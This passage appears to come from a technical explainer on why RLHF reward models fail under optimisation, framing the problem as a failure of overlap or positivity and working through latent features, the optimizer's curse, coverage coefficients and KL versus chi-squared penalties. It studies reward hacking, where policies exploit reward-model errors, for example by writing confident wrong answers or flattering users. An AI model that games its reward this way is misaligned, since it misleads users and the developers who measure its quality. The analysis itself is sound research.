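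These limits don't depend on the length of the text, but the divergence does. By the chain rule, the KL divergence between two distributions of texts is the sum, over tokens, of the average divergence in the choice of the next token given the ones before. A policy that turns an even choice between two words into a 60–40 choice diverges by 0.02 nats at that token. Similar changes at every token add up to 10 nats after 500 tokens. To stay within the limit for η = 0.01 over the same length, the policy could diverge by only 0.009 nats per token, which is roughly the effect of turning an even choice into a 57–43 one.

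The data only have to cover what π would write, so the lower limit on the density ratio is unnecessary. D'Amour and colleagues describe a one-sided condition of this kind for estimating a treatment's effect on the people who received it. Dropping the lower limit barely helps, though, because the allowance rises only to log((1 − η)/η), which is 2.2 nats for η = 0.1 and 4.6 nats for η = 0.01.

So a long response can break strict overlap through tiny changes in wording without the reward model misjudging it. The divergence between whole texts includes every difference, whether or not it affects anyone's judgement. One policy might build up 10 nats by preferring "large" to "big" and making hundreds of similar choices, while another builds up 10 nats by flattering the user. A reward model could be reliable for the first policy and badly wrong for the second.

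### Latent positivity

Two distributions over texts can overlap more in a summary of the text than in the text itself. Replacing each response with some of its features cannot increase the KL divergence between π and μ. D'Amour and colleagues discuss a medical version, the prognostic score, which Hansen introduced in 2008. It summarises a patient's variables while keeping all their information about the outcome. If such a summary exists, strict overlap in the summary is enough, and this is often a weaker requirement than strict overlap in all the variables.

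*Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings* (Saito and Joachims, 2022) applies the same reasoning to logged decisions. A site may never have recommended a particular film but may have recommended others of the same genre by the same director. If the film affects viewers only through those features, the log has to cover only the features. In a simulation with 5,000 actions, weighting the log by features gave about one-twelfth the mean squared error of weighting it by actions.

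Kobalczyk and van der Schaar formulate the idea for preference data. They divide the relevant features into those of the prompt, z_X, such as its topic or the type of task, and those of the response, z_T, such as its accuracy or length. They call these features latent because the dataset doesn't record them. Two assumptions then replace positivity over whole texts:

- Latent sufficiency: the reward depends on the prompt and response only through z_X and z_T.
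- Latent positivity: every combination of prompt features and features of the two responses has a probability above 0 and below 1, so 0 < P(Z_X = z_X, Z_T = z_T, Z′_T = z′_T) < 1.

With consistency and unconfoundedness, these assumptions imply that labellers choose between two new responses with the same odds as they chose between past responses with the same features. If labellers have often compared short accurate summaries with long accurate ones, we can use their choices to predict how they would judge a new pair of that kind, even though the wording is different.

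The prompt's features matter because they can change what makes a response good. For example, people may prefer brief summaries and longer stories. A reward model trained only on comparisons of summaries would then learn the wrong length preference for stories, even if the summaries covered every length.

Latent positivity is weaker than positivity over whole texts, but it's still demanding. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, and pairs of responses have about a trillion, so no preference dataset contains them all. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features, though, there are only 20 weights to learn, and the data need only vary enough to separate the features' effects. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar accordingly call their assumptions sufficient but not strictly necessary. Reward models must rely on some structure like this weighted sum, and where that structure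 is wrong, they will incorrectly score combinations that the data lack.

Leaving out a relevant feature causes a different problem. Saito and Joachims show that the resulting error in their weighted estimates depends on the product of three quantities: how uncertain the action remains once the features are known, how much the action affects the reward apart from those features, and how much the density ratio π/μ varies between actions that share them. If π equals μ, the ratio is always 1 and the error is zero. An omission that causes no error on the logged data can therefore cause one once the policy changes.

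Reward models can fail in a similar way, although the theorem doesn't cover them. If confident answers in the data are usually correct, a reward model that can't detect correctness can reward confidence instead and still predict most choices. Its predictions become unreliable once a policy learns to write confident answers that are wrong.

### Two experiments with correlated features

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how correlation between features in the training data affects reward models. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset of responses scored from 0 to 5 on several qualities. They set the true reward to one quarter of the truthfulness score plus three quarters of the instruction-following score, and used it to label pairs of responses. They then built training sets of 15,000 pairs in which the within-pair differences in the two scores had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9. The reward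 models were trained on the labels and embeddings of the texts, but not the scores.

Each model was tested on two sets of new responses. One set had the same correlation as the model's training set. The other contained only pairs in which one response was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, which made the correlation −0.8. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on either set.

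| Training correlation | Accuracy, same correlation | Accuracy, reversed correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The reversed test was 4.8 points harder for models trained without any correlation, so correlation in the training data doesn't explain the whole gap. One likely reason is that the two qualities favour different responses in these pairs, which leaves the responses' total rewards closer together. But the gap grew to 9.8 points at a correlation of 0.9. A developer who tested only on responses like the training data would have seen accuracy fall by just 1.7 points. The correlation across all of UltraFeedback is 0.63, so the third row is closest to ordinary conditions.

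Support in these training sets was thin but not absent. If the score differences follow a normal distribution, the two qualities conflict in ½ − arcsin(ρ)/π of pairs, where ρ is the correlation. That is half when ρ is 0 and 14%, or around 2,000 of the 15,000 pairs, when ρ is 0.9. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar accordingly describe the result as a statistical problem caused by a near-violation of positivity. With unlimited data, the effects of the two qualities could still be separated.

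Their second experiment removed some combinations altogether. In one part of Anthropic's public comparison dataset, labellers judged the helpfulness of responses to ordinary requests. In the other, they judged the harmlessness of responses to prompts meant to provoke bad behaviour. Siththaranjan and colleagues had added synthetic labels that judge each part by the other's objective, which let Kobalczyk and van der Schaar vary how often the objective matched the type of prompt. They trained models on 30,000 labelled pairs, specified which objective applied, and tested the models on mismatched cases, such as judging the helpfulness of a response to a harmful request.

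The study compared three designs. The plain model received the objective as an extra input. The two-headed model computed one set of features from the text and had a separate output for each objective. The adversarial model added a penalty if the shared features revealed which objective applied.

| Training pairs with matching objective | Plain | Two-headed | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
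| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

When the training data contained no mismatched pairs, all three models scored between 64% and 68% on matched pairs but just under 55% on mismatched ones. When 10% of the training pairs were mismatched, the score on mismatched pairs rose by more than five points for the adversarial model and by one point for the plain model. The adversarial model's advantage on these pairs therefore depended on having some of them in the training data. The labeller's aim is also a confounder in this experiment, so missing combinations may not explain the whole drop in score.

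### Apparent and real failures of overlap

Overlap can also fail only because of how we describe the text. *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) considers the effect of politeness on how soon an email gets a reply. To estimate this effect fairly, we should compare polite and rude emails that are otherwise alike. But if we adjust for everything in the email, we also adjust for the words that make it polite. The text determines whether the email is polite, so the propensity is always 0 or 1 and overlap fails completely.

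Their remedy is to discard information that reveals only the treatment. They train a language model to predict two outcomes for each text, one as if it were polite and one as if it were rude, and adjust for these two predictions instead of the full text. The predictions keep the information that affects the outcome, but they need not reveal whether the text is polite. Analysts can then check whether texts with similar predictions include both polite and rude ones. If an email's subject determined both its tone and its reply time, there would be a real failure of overlap, which would also appear in the predictions.

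Gui and Veitch compared this method with using the model's outcome predictions alone, in tests on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. With high noise, strong confounding and a true effect of 1, the method reduced the average error from 0.548 to 0.049. Its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 80% of runs, while those from the predictions alone never did. The method had the larger error in only one of the eight settings, but its intervals contained the true effect in fewer than 95% of runs in all eight.

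The difference between apparent and real failures helps with some harder cases:

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar point out that complete answers tend to be long, so answers that are both complete and short may be nearly absent from the data. Latent positivity concerns this combination, so it can fail even when labellers have seen many complete answers and many short ones. If completeness and brevity contribute separately to the reward, a model can still score the combination by adding their effects. But if most short answers in the data are incomplete, the model may have learned to penalise brevity itself, and it would then undervalue some of the best answers.

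If all the labelled responses are in English, a Swahili answer looks far outside the data. But if people would judge it by the same features and in the same way, overlap only appears to fail. In practice, the reward model also has to recognise those features in Swahili, and whether it can depends on how its underlying language model represents the two languages. Labels on English responses can't show whether it can, or whether Swahili speakers have different standards for, say, politeness.

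If labelled answers have between 50 and 500 words and a policy starts writing 3,000-word answers, the feature is familiar but its value is new, and positivity really does fail. For example, suppose the true reward is −(z − 5)², where z measures some stylistic feature, and the labelled responses have values of z from 1 to 3. Over that range the reward rises from −16 to −4. A straight line through those two points predicts a reward of 32 at z = 9, where the true reward is −16. Because length and many other features vary continuously, latent positivity has to apply to ranges of values, and whether it holds depends on the ranges chosen. If "over 300 words" counts as one category, the data appear to cover the 3,000-word answer because that category also includes labelled answers of up to 500 words.

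### Who decides which features count?

In all these cases, whether there is overlap depends on the list of features. The longest possible list is the full text, which is sufficient but has almost no overlap. The shortest is the true reward, which is sufficient by definition and would have overlap as long as there were labelled responses across the range of rewards. But using it requires already knowing the true reward. Gui and Veitch's method comes close by summarising a text by its predicted outcomes, and they acknowledge that the overlap check is informative only if those predictions are good.

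Between these extremes there is a trade-off. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2024), in *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language*, study the effect of one attribute of a text while adjusting for a simplified description of the rest. They bound the error caused by what the description omits:

error² ≤ σ² · ν² · C_Y² · C_D²

Here σ² is the average squared error in predicting the outcome, and ν² is the average squared weight that the estimator gives an observation. Lin and colleagues can estimate both from data, but the analyst must use judgement to choose C_Y and C_D, which express how much the omitted features might explain about the outcome and the weights. A richer description usually lowers σ² but raises ν² by making the attribute easier to predict. If the rest of the text gives no information about a yes-or-no attribute that half the texts have, ν² is 4. If it always predicts the attribute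 with 99% certainty, ν² is about 101.

Leaving out features can even reduce an estimator's total error. Saito and Joachims gave their estimator 20 features, all of which affected the reward, and then withheld some. Total error was lowest with four missing, because omitting them reduced variance by more than it increased bias. However, that result is for a fixed target policy, and a policy trained to maximise a score may learn to exploit features that the score omits.

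Kobalczyk and van der Schaar doubt that anyone could list all the relevant features and label every response for them, so models must learn the features from data. In doing so, models may pick up features that merely accompany the ones people care about. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that policies trained with a reward model designed to avoid this were 1.5% more accurate on mathematics benchmarks similar to the training data and 1.1% more accurate on others. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose changing the data instead, by generating pairs of responses that differ in a single feature and asking labellers to explain their choices.

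*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to see which features a dataset can measure. If both responses in every pair express the same values, we can't learn from labellers' choices which values they prefer, however many pairs there are. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the difference between the embeddings of the two responses in each pair. This network breaks the differences into a small number of recurring features. They used 32 features per dataset, with about four active in any pair. In predicting choices, these features achieved on average 67% of a full reward model's improvement over chance.

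How developers sample responses strongly affects what a dataset can measure. PRISM and Community Alignment gave annotators the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model would answer. Community Alignment asked a single model for responses with diverse values, which differed more in content.

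Labellers also disagree about which features are good. In Anthropic's data, engaging with violent or illegal requests instead of refusing lowered a response's win rate by 14 percentage points. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowered the win rate by 31 points. A developer who combines the two datasets has good coverage of refusals, but the labels conflict on how to reward them.

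Movva and colleagues' method can run before anyone labels the responses, so developers can find missing variation while it's still easy to add. But it finds only features that vary in the responses it examines. If an optimised policy develops a habit that appears in none of those responses, the method won't list it, and overlap in the listed features may look good even as the policy moves outside the data.

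## How a poorly supported response gets a high score

A reward model scores every response a policy writes, including responses with features that labellers rarely compared. The idea that having so few comparisons could cause overoptimisation comes from a small example in *Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024). A prompt has three possible responses. Response 1 has a true reward of 1, and the other two have a true reward of 0. Labellers compare response 1 with response 2 a thousand times, but with response 3 only once.

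### One unlucky comparison

Suppose response 1 has a true reward of 1, responses 2 and 3 each have a true reward of 0, and the data compare response 1 with response 2 a thousand times and with response 3 once. Under the Bradley-Terry model, response 1 has a 73% chance of winning each comparison. It will win about 730 of the thousand against response 2, which puts the estimated gap in reward close to its true value of 1, with a standard error of about 0.07. Response 3 has a 27% chance of winning its single comparison. If it does, the best fit gives it an infinite reward, because nothing else in the data limits the gap. A policy that maximises the estimated reward will then always write response 3 and get a true reward of 0.

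A bigger dataset doesn't help if its rarest pairs still appear only about once. Zhu and colleagues consider n comparisons, each of which compares responses 1 and 3 with probability 1/n. This pair appears exactly once in about 37% of datasets, and response 3 wins that comparison 27% of the time, so the policy goes wrong in about 10% of datasets, whatever their size. The example concerns thin support rather than absent support, since the estimates do converge to the true rewards if the pair's probability stays fixed as n grows.

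Real prompts have many rare responses. If ten responses with a true reward of 0 are each compared with response 1 once, the chance that at least one of them wins is 1 − 0.73^10, or about 96%. The number of rare responses affects overoptimisation curves because these are averages over many prompts. With one rare response, a policy that fully maximises the estimated reward chooses response 1 in 73% of cases. Its average true reward is therefore 0.73, compared with 0.5 for choosing between responses 1 and 2 at random. With ten rare responses, the policy's average is 0.04.

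The estimate doesn't have to be infinite to do damage. Suppose that training stops when r̂(3) has reached 3, and that the estimates for the other two responses are correct. Suppose also that π_ref writes responses 1 and 2 49.5% of the time each, and response 3 only 1% of the time. The policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r̂(y)/β), where β is the price of moving away from π_ref:

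| β | Share of response 3 | KL from π_ref | Average proxy reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1% | 0 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10% | 0.24 nats | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| 1/2 | 49% | 1.7 nats | 1.93 | 0.45 |
| 1/3 | 89% | 3.8 nats | 2.77 | 0.11 |

The true reward rises at first because the policy moves from response 2 to response 1, then falls as the policy shifts to response 3. One error on one rare response is thus enough to produce the rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured.

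Zhu and colleagues also trained a small language model, using a 6-billion-parameter reward model to supply the true reward. With the ordinary loss, the true reward started to fall within a few thousand training steps. The true reward kept growing when they gradually replaced each label with the probability predicted by the reward model they were training, which pulls the labels of rarely compared responses towards 50%. This fits the thin-data explanation, but the change also reduced overfitting in general, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of rare responses. Zhu and colleagues allow that bias in the preference data, as well as noise, may contribute.

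### Why the highest estimate tends to be too high

An optimiser picks the responses with the highest estimates, which disproportionately have positive errors. This selection causes the upward bias in the estimates of the chosen responses. Positivity failure doesn't by itself make an estimate too high. In the three-response example, the estimate for response 3 is more likely to be too low, since response 3 loses its only comparison 73% of the time.

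*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this effect and showed that a person who always chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is right on average. *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof. The chosen option's estimate is at least as high as the truly best option's, and its true value is no higher. Its error (estimate minus true value) is therefore at least as large as the truly best option's error, which averages zero.

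If three options are all worth 0, and each estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten options it averages 1.54. This inflation shrinks when the options' true values differ. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction gives the corrected figures for three options with true values of −Δ, 0 and Δ. At Δ = 1, the expected disappointment is 0.54 and the chance of choosing the best option is 73%. At Δ = 3, the figures are 0.07 and 98%.

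To bring in the amount of data, suppose that several responses have the same true reward r, and that the reward model estimates each one separately:

r̂(a) = r + ε(a), where ε(a) has mean 0 and variance 1/n(a)

Here n(a) is the number of comparisons that include response a, and the errors are normal and independent. If ten responses have n comparisons each, the highest estimate averages r + 1.54/√n. That estimate is inflated, but every response is equally likely to have it.

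Unequal comparison counts change which response gets the highest estimate. Suppose that twenty responses are equally good, but ten common ones have 100 comparisons each and ten rare ones have one each. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the common responses and 1 for the rare ones. The rare responses account for 1% of the comparisons, but one of them gets the highest estimate more than 99% of the time, and its score is about 1.5 too high on average. *Bayesian Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Large Action Spaces* (2024) makes the related point that pessimism, which lowers the estimates of uncertain actions, doesn't change which action is chosen if all are equally uncertain. The policy in this example loses no true reward by choosing a rare response, since all twenty are equally good.

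The same effect occurs outside language models. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) traces it through several literatures, under names such as the winner's curse and post-decision surprise, and treats it as an instance of regression to the mean. It also points out that correcting an inflated estimate afterwards doesn't improve a bad policy.

The problem is particularly clear in recommender systems, because their logs contain thousands of showings of popular items and few of anything else. Cief, Kveton and Kompan (2022), in *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank*, compare a restaurant that averages 5.0 over 5 reviews with one that averages 4.8 over 1,000. A system that ranks by average will recommend the first. It will also prefer an item that one user saw and clicked to an item that half of several thousand users clicked. Jeunen and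 Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, apply the optimiser's curse to reward models fitted to such logs. In their simulations, correcting for it helped most when the logging policy had explored little and there were few data and many possible actions, which is when the largest of the model's errors should be greatest.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, had already worked out how errors of each sign affect a choice. Write y* for the truly best response and ŷ for the one with the highest estimate. Then

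r*(y*) − r*(ŷ) ≤ min over y of { [r*(y*) − r*(y)] + [r*(y) − r̂(y)] } + max over y of [r̂(y) − r*(y)]

The left-hand side is the true reward lost by trusting the estimates. The minimum is small if at least one good response isn't badly underrated, but the maximum is small only if the model doesn't badly overrate any response. A dataset full of excellent responses therefore doesn't guarantee a small loss, because the model may still badly overrate other responses.

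### From an inflated score to a worse response

The full argument from thin data to overoptimisation has four premises:

1. The comparisons determine r̂ only where the behaviour distribution μ has enough mass.
2. Optimisation moves probability towards responses with high r̂.
3. Some of the errors on poorly supported responses are large and positive.
4. The responses that optimisation reaches are truly worse than the ones they displace.

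The first three premises imply that the proxy reward will be inflated, but not that the true reward will fall, as the example of twenty equally good responses shows. Showing that it will fall also requires the fourth premise. Each premise is open to a serious objection.

#### Do the comparisons leave rare responses undetermined?

Reward models compute every score from shared features, so labels on common responses also affect the scores of rare ones. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses an idealised case in which the true reward is a weighted sum of features that vary in the data. The reward model's error then lies entirely in directions that the data don't span. A response with familiar features gets the right score even if nobody has compared anything like it. A single unlucky label also can't send one response's reward to infinity without affecting the others.

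This is a good objection to the three-response example taken literally, but the same problem arises for features. Suppose the two responses differ by one unit of accuracy in 990 comparisons, and by one unit of some stylistic habit in another 10. If the choices are fairly even, the standard error of a feature's fitted weight is about 2/√n, where n is the number of comparisons in which that feature differs. This gives 0.06 for accuracy and 0.6 for the habit. If a policy produces responses with five units of the habit, the standard error of the habit's contribution to the reward is five times as large, about 3. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) cites a 2023 theorem by Zhu and others to make the same point, that maximising a fitted reward function can fail when the data cover the target policy poorly, even if the function has the right form.

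Shared features also make errors correlated. Smith and Winkler's analysis implies that positive correlation reduces the inflation, because there are fewer separate errors to choose among. If two estimates always have the same error, choosing the higher one adds no inflation. But an error in a feature's weight affects every response that has the feature, so a policy can get inflated scores by adopting a style of writing that scores too well, without having to find one unusual response.

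#### Will optimisation find the errors?

An overrated response does no harm if the policy never produces it. If π_ref writes a response once in a million times, best-of-1,000 sampling has a 0.1% chance of drawing it. More generally, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Whether or Where?* that under best-of-N sampling, a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores can change the average true reward by at most Nδ times the range of possible rewards. If the flaw affects only the top one in 10,000 scores, it can lower the average true reward of best-of-100 sampling by at most 1% of that range. The bound loosens as N grows. With N = 64, about half of the selected responses come from the top 1% of scores.

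Reinforcement learning can go further, because each update changes what the policy samples next. The KL penalty may not prevent this. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) considers comparisons collected from other models, where a response can be common under π_ref but almost absent from the data. The policy can then shift towards that response with little increase in KL divergence from π_ref.

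#### Are the errors large and positive?

If a reward model gave all unfamiliar responses low scores, optimisation would avoid them. Ordinary training tends to do this to some extent. Zhu and colleagues show that if all rewards start out equal, one gradient step makes each response's reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In their example, response 1 would have about 460 more wins than losses, while response 3 would have only one more, even after its lucky win. Response 1 is still well ahead after that step, which may help explain why developers usually train reward models for only one or two passes over the data.

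Limits on the rewards don't remove the problem, because even bounded errors can be larger than the real differences between responses. Rashidinejad and Tian confine both the true rewards and the fitted parameters to the range from 0 to 1, and give the best response more than half of the data. They construct cases with three responses in which direct alignment algorithms, including the widely used direct preference optimisation (DPO), lose more than 0.15 in true reward with a probability of at least 1/(e(1 + e)), or about 10%.

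The errors don't have to be positive on average. If they are spread evenly around zero and the policy can choose among many responses with fairly independent errors, some of those errors will be large and positive. Such errors are least likely when a few shared features explain nearly all of the score and the data measure each feature well.

#### Are the responses that win really worse?

Random errors aren't enough to make the true reward fall. Gui and colleagues analyse best-of-N when the score equals a bounded true reward plus an error. The outcome depends on how quickly large errors become rare, and on whether their spread varies with quality:

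| Error in the score | Average true reward as N grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Never falls, and approaches the highest possible value |
| Laplace, independent of quality | Never falls, but levels off below the highest possible value |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Returns to the average of an unselected response, losing any earlier gain |
| Normal, with the widest spread for poor responses | Can fall below the average of an unselected response |

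With independent normal errors, a higher score is always evidence of a better response, even if the score is inflated. But when poor responses have the widest errors, extreme scores come mostly from poor responses, because a good response with a small error rarely scores that high. The usual accuracy tests can miss this problem. In one simulated case, the scores still ranked responses with an accuracy of 0.83 even though the true reward fell.

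Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, give a formula for where the turn comes. Suppose that the scores of correct responses are normal with mean m_c and standard deviation s_c, and those of wrong responses are normal with mean m_w and standard deviation s_w. If m_c > m_w but s_w > s_c, the best wrong response catches up with the best correct one at roughly

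N = exp( (m_c − m_w)² / (2(s_w − s_c)²) )

As before, we assume that the variance of an error is 1/n(a). If correct responses score 1 higher than wrong ones on average, and each correct response has four comparisons while each wrong response has one, the standard deviations of their errors are 0.5 and 1, and the turn comes at about N = 7. With 16 and 4 comparisons, the standard deviations halve and the turn moves to about N = 3,000. The formula is a rough approximation, especially at small N, but it suggests that having few comparisons can do a lot of harm at one level of optimisation and very little at another.

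The fourth premise therefore depends largely on whether rare responses tend to be bad. Buckman and colleagues argue that an overrated policy is probably a bad one, because bad policies vastly outnumber good ones and any dataset leaves the value of most of them uncertain. The same reasoning seems to apply to text. Most possible texts are poor answers, and a competent model seldom writes them, so they get few labels.

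But the data can also come from a weaker model than the one being trained. Good responses would then be rare in the data, and an unfamiliar response might be better than the one it replaced. This seems most likely early in optimisation, while the policy is still correcting obvious faults in π_ref.

Evidence from recommender systems supports the distinction between an inflated score and a real loss. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Recommender Systems* (2023) summarises two studies by Jeunen and Goethals in which lowering the scores of uncertain items consistently reduced the disappointment and could also raise the click rate significantly. If the overrated items had been as good as the ones they displaced, lowering their scores would have made the estimates more accurate without raising the click rate.

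A fall in true reward looks less common for language models. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 responses per prompt from each of four language models. Failures among the top scores were rare, and all were in code generation. The study covered only tasks whose answers a program could check, and 32 responses are too few to show what happens under much stronger optimisation. Still, the result counts against treating a fall in true reward as the normal consequence of an imperfect reward model.

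The true reward can also fall when data is not scarce. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* compares two proxies for the same five possible outputs. The first overrates two poor outputs that together make up 4% of what the original policy produces. As N increases in best-of-N selection, the true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.68 and then falls towards 0.10. The second proxy makes its largest error on an output that the policy already produces half the time, and the true reward falls from the start. An early rise followed by a fall therefore suggests errors on rare responses more strongly than a fall alone does, though other errors could produce the same curve.

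### Good responses that the data undervalue

Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two ways sparse data can mislead a policy. In what they call Type I reward hacking, a poor response with few comparisons looks good by chance and the policy learns to favour it, as in the three-response example. In Type II, a good response with few comparisons looks bad by chance and the policy learns to avoid it.

Suppose π_ref writes an excellent response (true reward 1) 80% of the time and a mediocre one (true reward 0) the other 20%. The comparisons came from other models, so they measure the mediocre response well but include the excellent one only once. There is a 27% chance that the excellent response lost that comparison. If it did, the fitted reward model scores it far too low, and optimisation moves the policy to the mediocre response. The average true reward then falls from 0.8 to 0.

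The optimised policy's response has a correct score, so this failure never appears as an inflated score. Labellers asked to check whether the optimised policy's responses deserved their scores would find nothing wrong, because the error is in the score of a response that the policy has stopped writing. To find it, a developer would have to compare the optimised policy's responses with π_ref's, or collect more labels on π_ref's responses.

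Rashidinejad and Tian prove that the same family of algorithms can fail in this way even when the initial policy is the best available. With a probability of at least 10%, training lowers the true reward by more than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Staying close to the initial policy would limit the loss, but the KL penalties in these algorithms are not enough to prevent it. Buckman and colleagues' bound suggests that the loss will be small if the data also cover another response of nearly the same quality, because the policy can move to that one instead.

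Some protections against promoting bad responses make it easier to miss good ones. For example, after a single gradient step, a response's reward depends on its wins minus its losses, so an excellent response that won its only comparison will rank below a decent one that won 700 out of 1,000. Pessimism has a similar drawback because it lowers the scores of all uncertain responses, including good ones.

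In Rashidinejad and Tian's experiments, language models trained with DPO and a related method sometimes became much worse at school mathematics problems, while models trained with their own method kept or improved their accuracy. If the data undervalued good responses, we would expect a model to lose skills it already had. However, their method guards against both failures, so we can't tell from the mathematics scores alone which one it prevented.

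## How coverage limits the damage from optimisation

The damage from an overrated response depends on how much more often the optimised policy produces it than it appeared in the data used to measure the reward model's errors. The coverage coefficient measures this increase, and we can use it to calculate the worst loss that a given amount of optimisation could cause.

### The coverage coefficient

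Suppose that a developer has measured the reward model's error on responses from a distribution q, and that the average squared error there is

ε² = E_q[(r̂(x,y) − r*(x,y))²]

The coverage coefficient of a policy π is

C = E_π[π(y|x) / q(y|x)]

C is the density ratio π/q, averaged over the responses that π produces. If π equals q, C is 1, its minimum. If π produces only responses from a set with total probability 0.1 under q, in the same relative proportions as q, C is 10. If π sometimes produces a response that q never does, positivity fails and C is infinite. Strict overlap limits the density ratio for every response, whereas a bound on C limits only its average.

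The average error on the responses that π writes can't exceed √(C·ε²). The proof takes three steps:

E_π[|r̂ − r*|] = E_q[(π/q) · |r̂ − r*|]

≤ √(E_q[(π/q)²]) · √(E_q[(r̂ − r*)²])

= √(C·ε²)

The first step reweights responses from q to stand in for responses from π, as inverse propensity weighting does. The second applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares. The third holds because the average of (π/q)² over q equals the average of π/q over π, which is C.

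We can check this on the earlier example, in which π_ref produces two ordinary responses 49.5% of the time each and a third response 1% of the time. The reward model scores the third response 3 too high and the others correctly. If q is π_ref, then ε² is 0.01 × 9 = 0.09, so ε is 0.3.

| KL penalty β | C | Largest average error allowed | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 1 | 0.30 | 0.03 |
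| 1 | 2.0 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 1/2 | 24.7 | 1.49 | 1.48 |
| 1/3 | 78.5 | 2.66 | 2.66 |

The bound is almost exact in the last two rows because the policy has concentrated on the response that the model overrates. If the same ε had come from an error on response 2, the policy in the last row would have an average error of only 0.002, because it rarely produces response 2. C and ε therefore limit how large the error can be, but the actual error depends on whether the policy moves towards responses that the model scores wrongly.

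We can also bound the loss of true reward. An error that is the same for every response to a prompt doesn't matter here, so let s² be the variance of the reward model's error under q. By the same reasoning as before,

true gain ≥ proxy gain − √((C − 1)·s²)

where both gains compare π with q. With β = 1 in the example, the proxy reward rises by 0.43 and the last term is 0.29, so the true reward must rise by at least 0.14. It actually rises by 0.16. With β = 1/3, the proxy reward rises by 2.24 but the last term is 2.63, so the true reward could fall by 0.39, and it does.

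### Why a small KL divergence is not enough

The quantity C − 1 is the χ² (chi-squared) divergence between π and q, although some authors halve it. Like the KL divergence, it is zero when the two distributions are identical. KL averages the logarithm of the density ratio, however, while C averages the ratio itself. C is always at least e^KL, but it can be far larger, because taking logarithms hides very large ratios. These three policies all have a KL divergence of 6.2 nats from π_ref:

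| Policy | C | Largest average error if ε = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Writes only one five-hundredth of what π_ref writes, in the same proportions | 500 | 0.02 |
| Best-of-1,350 sampling | 675 | 0.03 |
| Half the time writes a response that π_ref writes once in a million times, and otherwise behaves like π_ref | 250,000 | 0.50 |

If the reward model scores the one-in-a-million response 1 point too high and everything else correctly, ε is exactly 0.001, which is very small on a scale from 0 to 1. The third policy still has an average error of 0.5, and the KL divergence doesn't distinguish it from the other two.

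By the general formula in *The Importance of Online Data*, by Song, Swamy and colleagues, a policy that has a KL divergence of κ and gives a response probability p may have a density ratio as high as about e^(κ/p) for that response. With κ = 1 nat and p = 10%, the ratio can reach 22,000. Their guarantee for RLHF therefore also assumes that the ratio stays reasonably small for every policy within the KL limit.

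DPO needs a stronger assumption, because its loss controls the policy only on the responses in the dataset. Song and colleagues construct a case with three possible responses, where π_ref generates only two. DPO can fit the rewards of those two almost perfectly and still give some probability to the third, which makes the policy's KL divergence from π_ref infinite. Reinforcement learning measures KL on the policy's own samples, so its penalty would rule that policy out.

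In Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, the proposed remedy is to penalise the χ² divergence. The two penalties lead to different optimal policies:

KL penalty: π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r̂(x,y)/β)

χ² penalty: π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r̂(x,y) − λ)/β)

Here λ is a threshold that makes the probabilities add up to 1. A response's probability grows exponentially with its score under the KL penalty and linearly under the χ² penalty. If scores lie between 0 and 1 and β is 0.1, the KL penalty allows the policy to write a response up to 22,000 times as often as π_ref does, while the χ² penalty allows at most 11 times as often.

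In the three-response example, the highest true reward under any KL penalty is 0.66. The best χ² penalty achieves 0.94, because it can drop response 2 altogether while giving response 3 only 6% of the probability. Both penalties fail if β is too small, since the policy then writes response 3 nearly all the time.

### Best-of-N sampling

Best-of-N is the easiest method to analyse because its density ratio has a simple formula. Let u be the share of π_ref's responses that score lower than a given response. That response wins if the other N − 1 draws all score lower, which has a probability of u^(N−1), and it could be any one of the N draws. If no two responses have the same score, its density ratio to π_ref is therefore N·u^(N−1), which never exceeds N. Averaging gives

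C = ∫₀¹ (N·u^(N−1))² du = N²/(2N − 1)

or roughly N/2. Suppose that rewards run from 0 to 1 and that ε is 0.1:

| N | KL from π_ref | C | Largest average error allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 nats | 2.3 | 0.15 |
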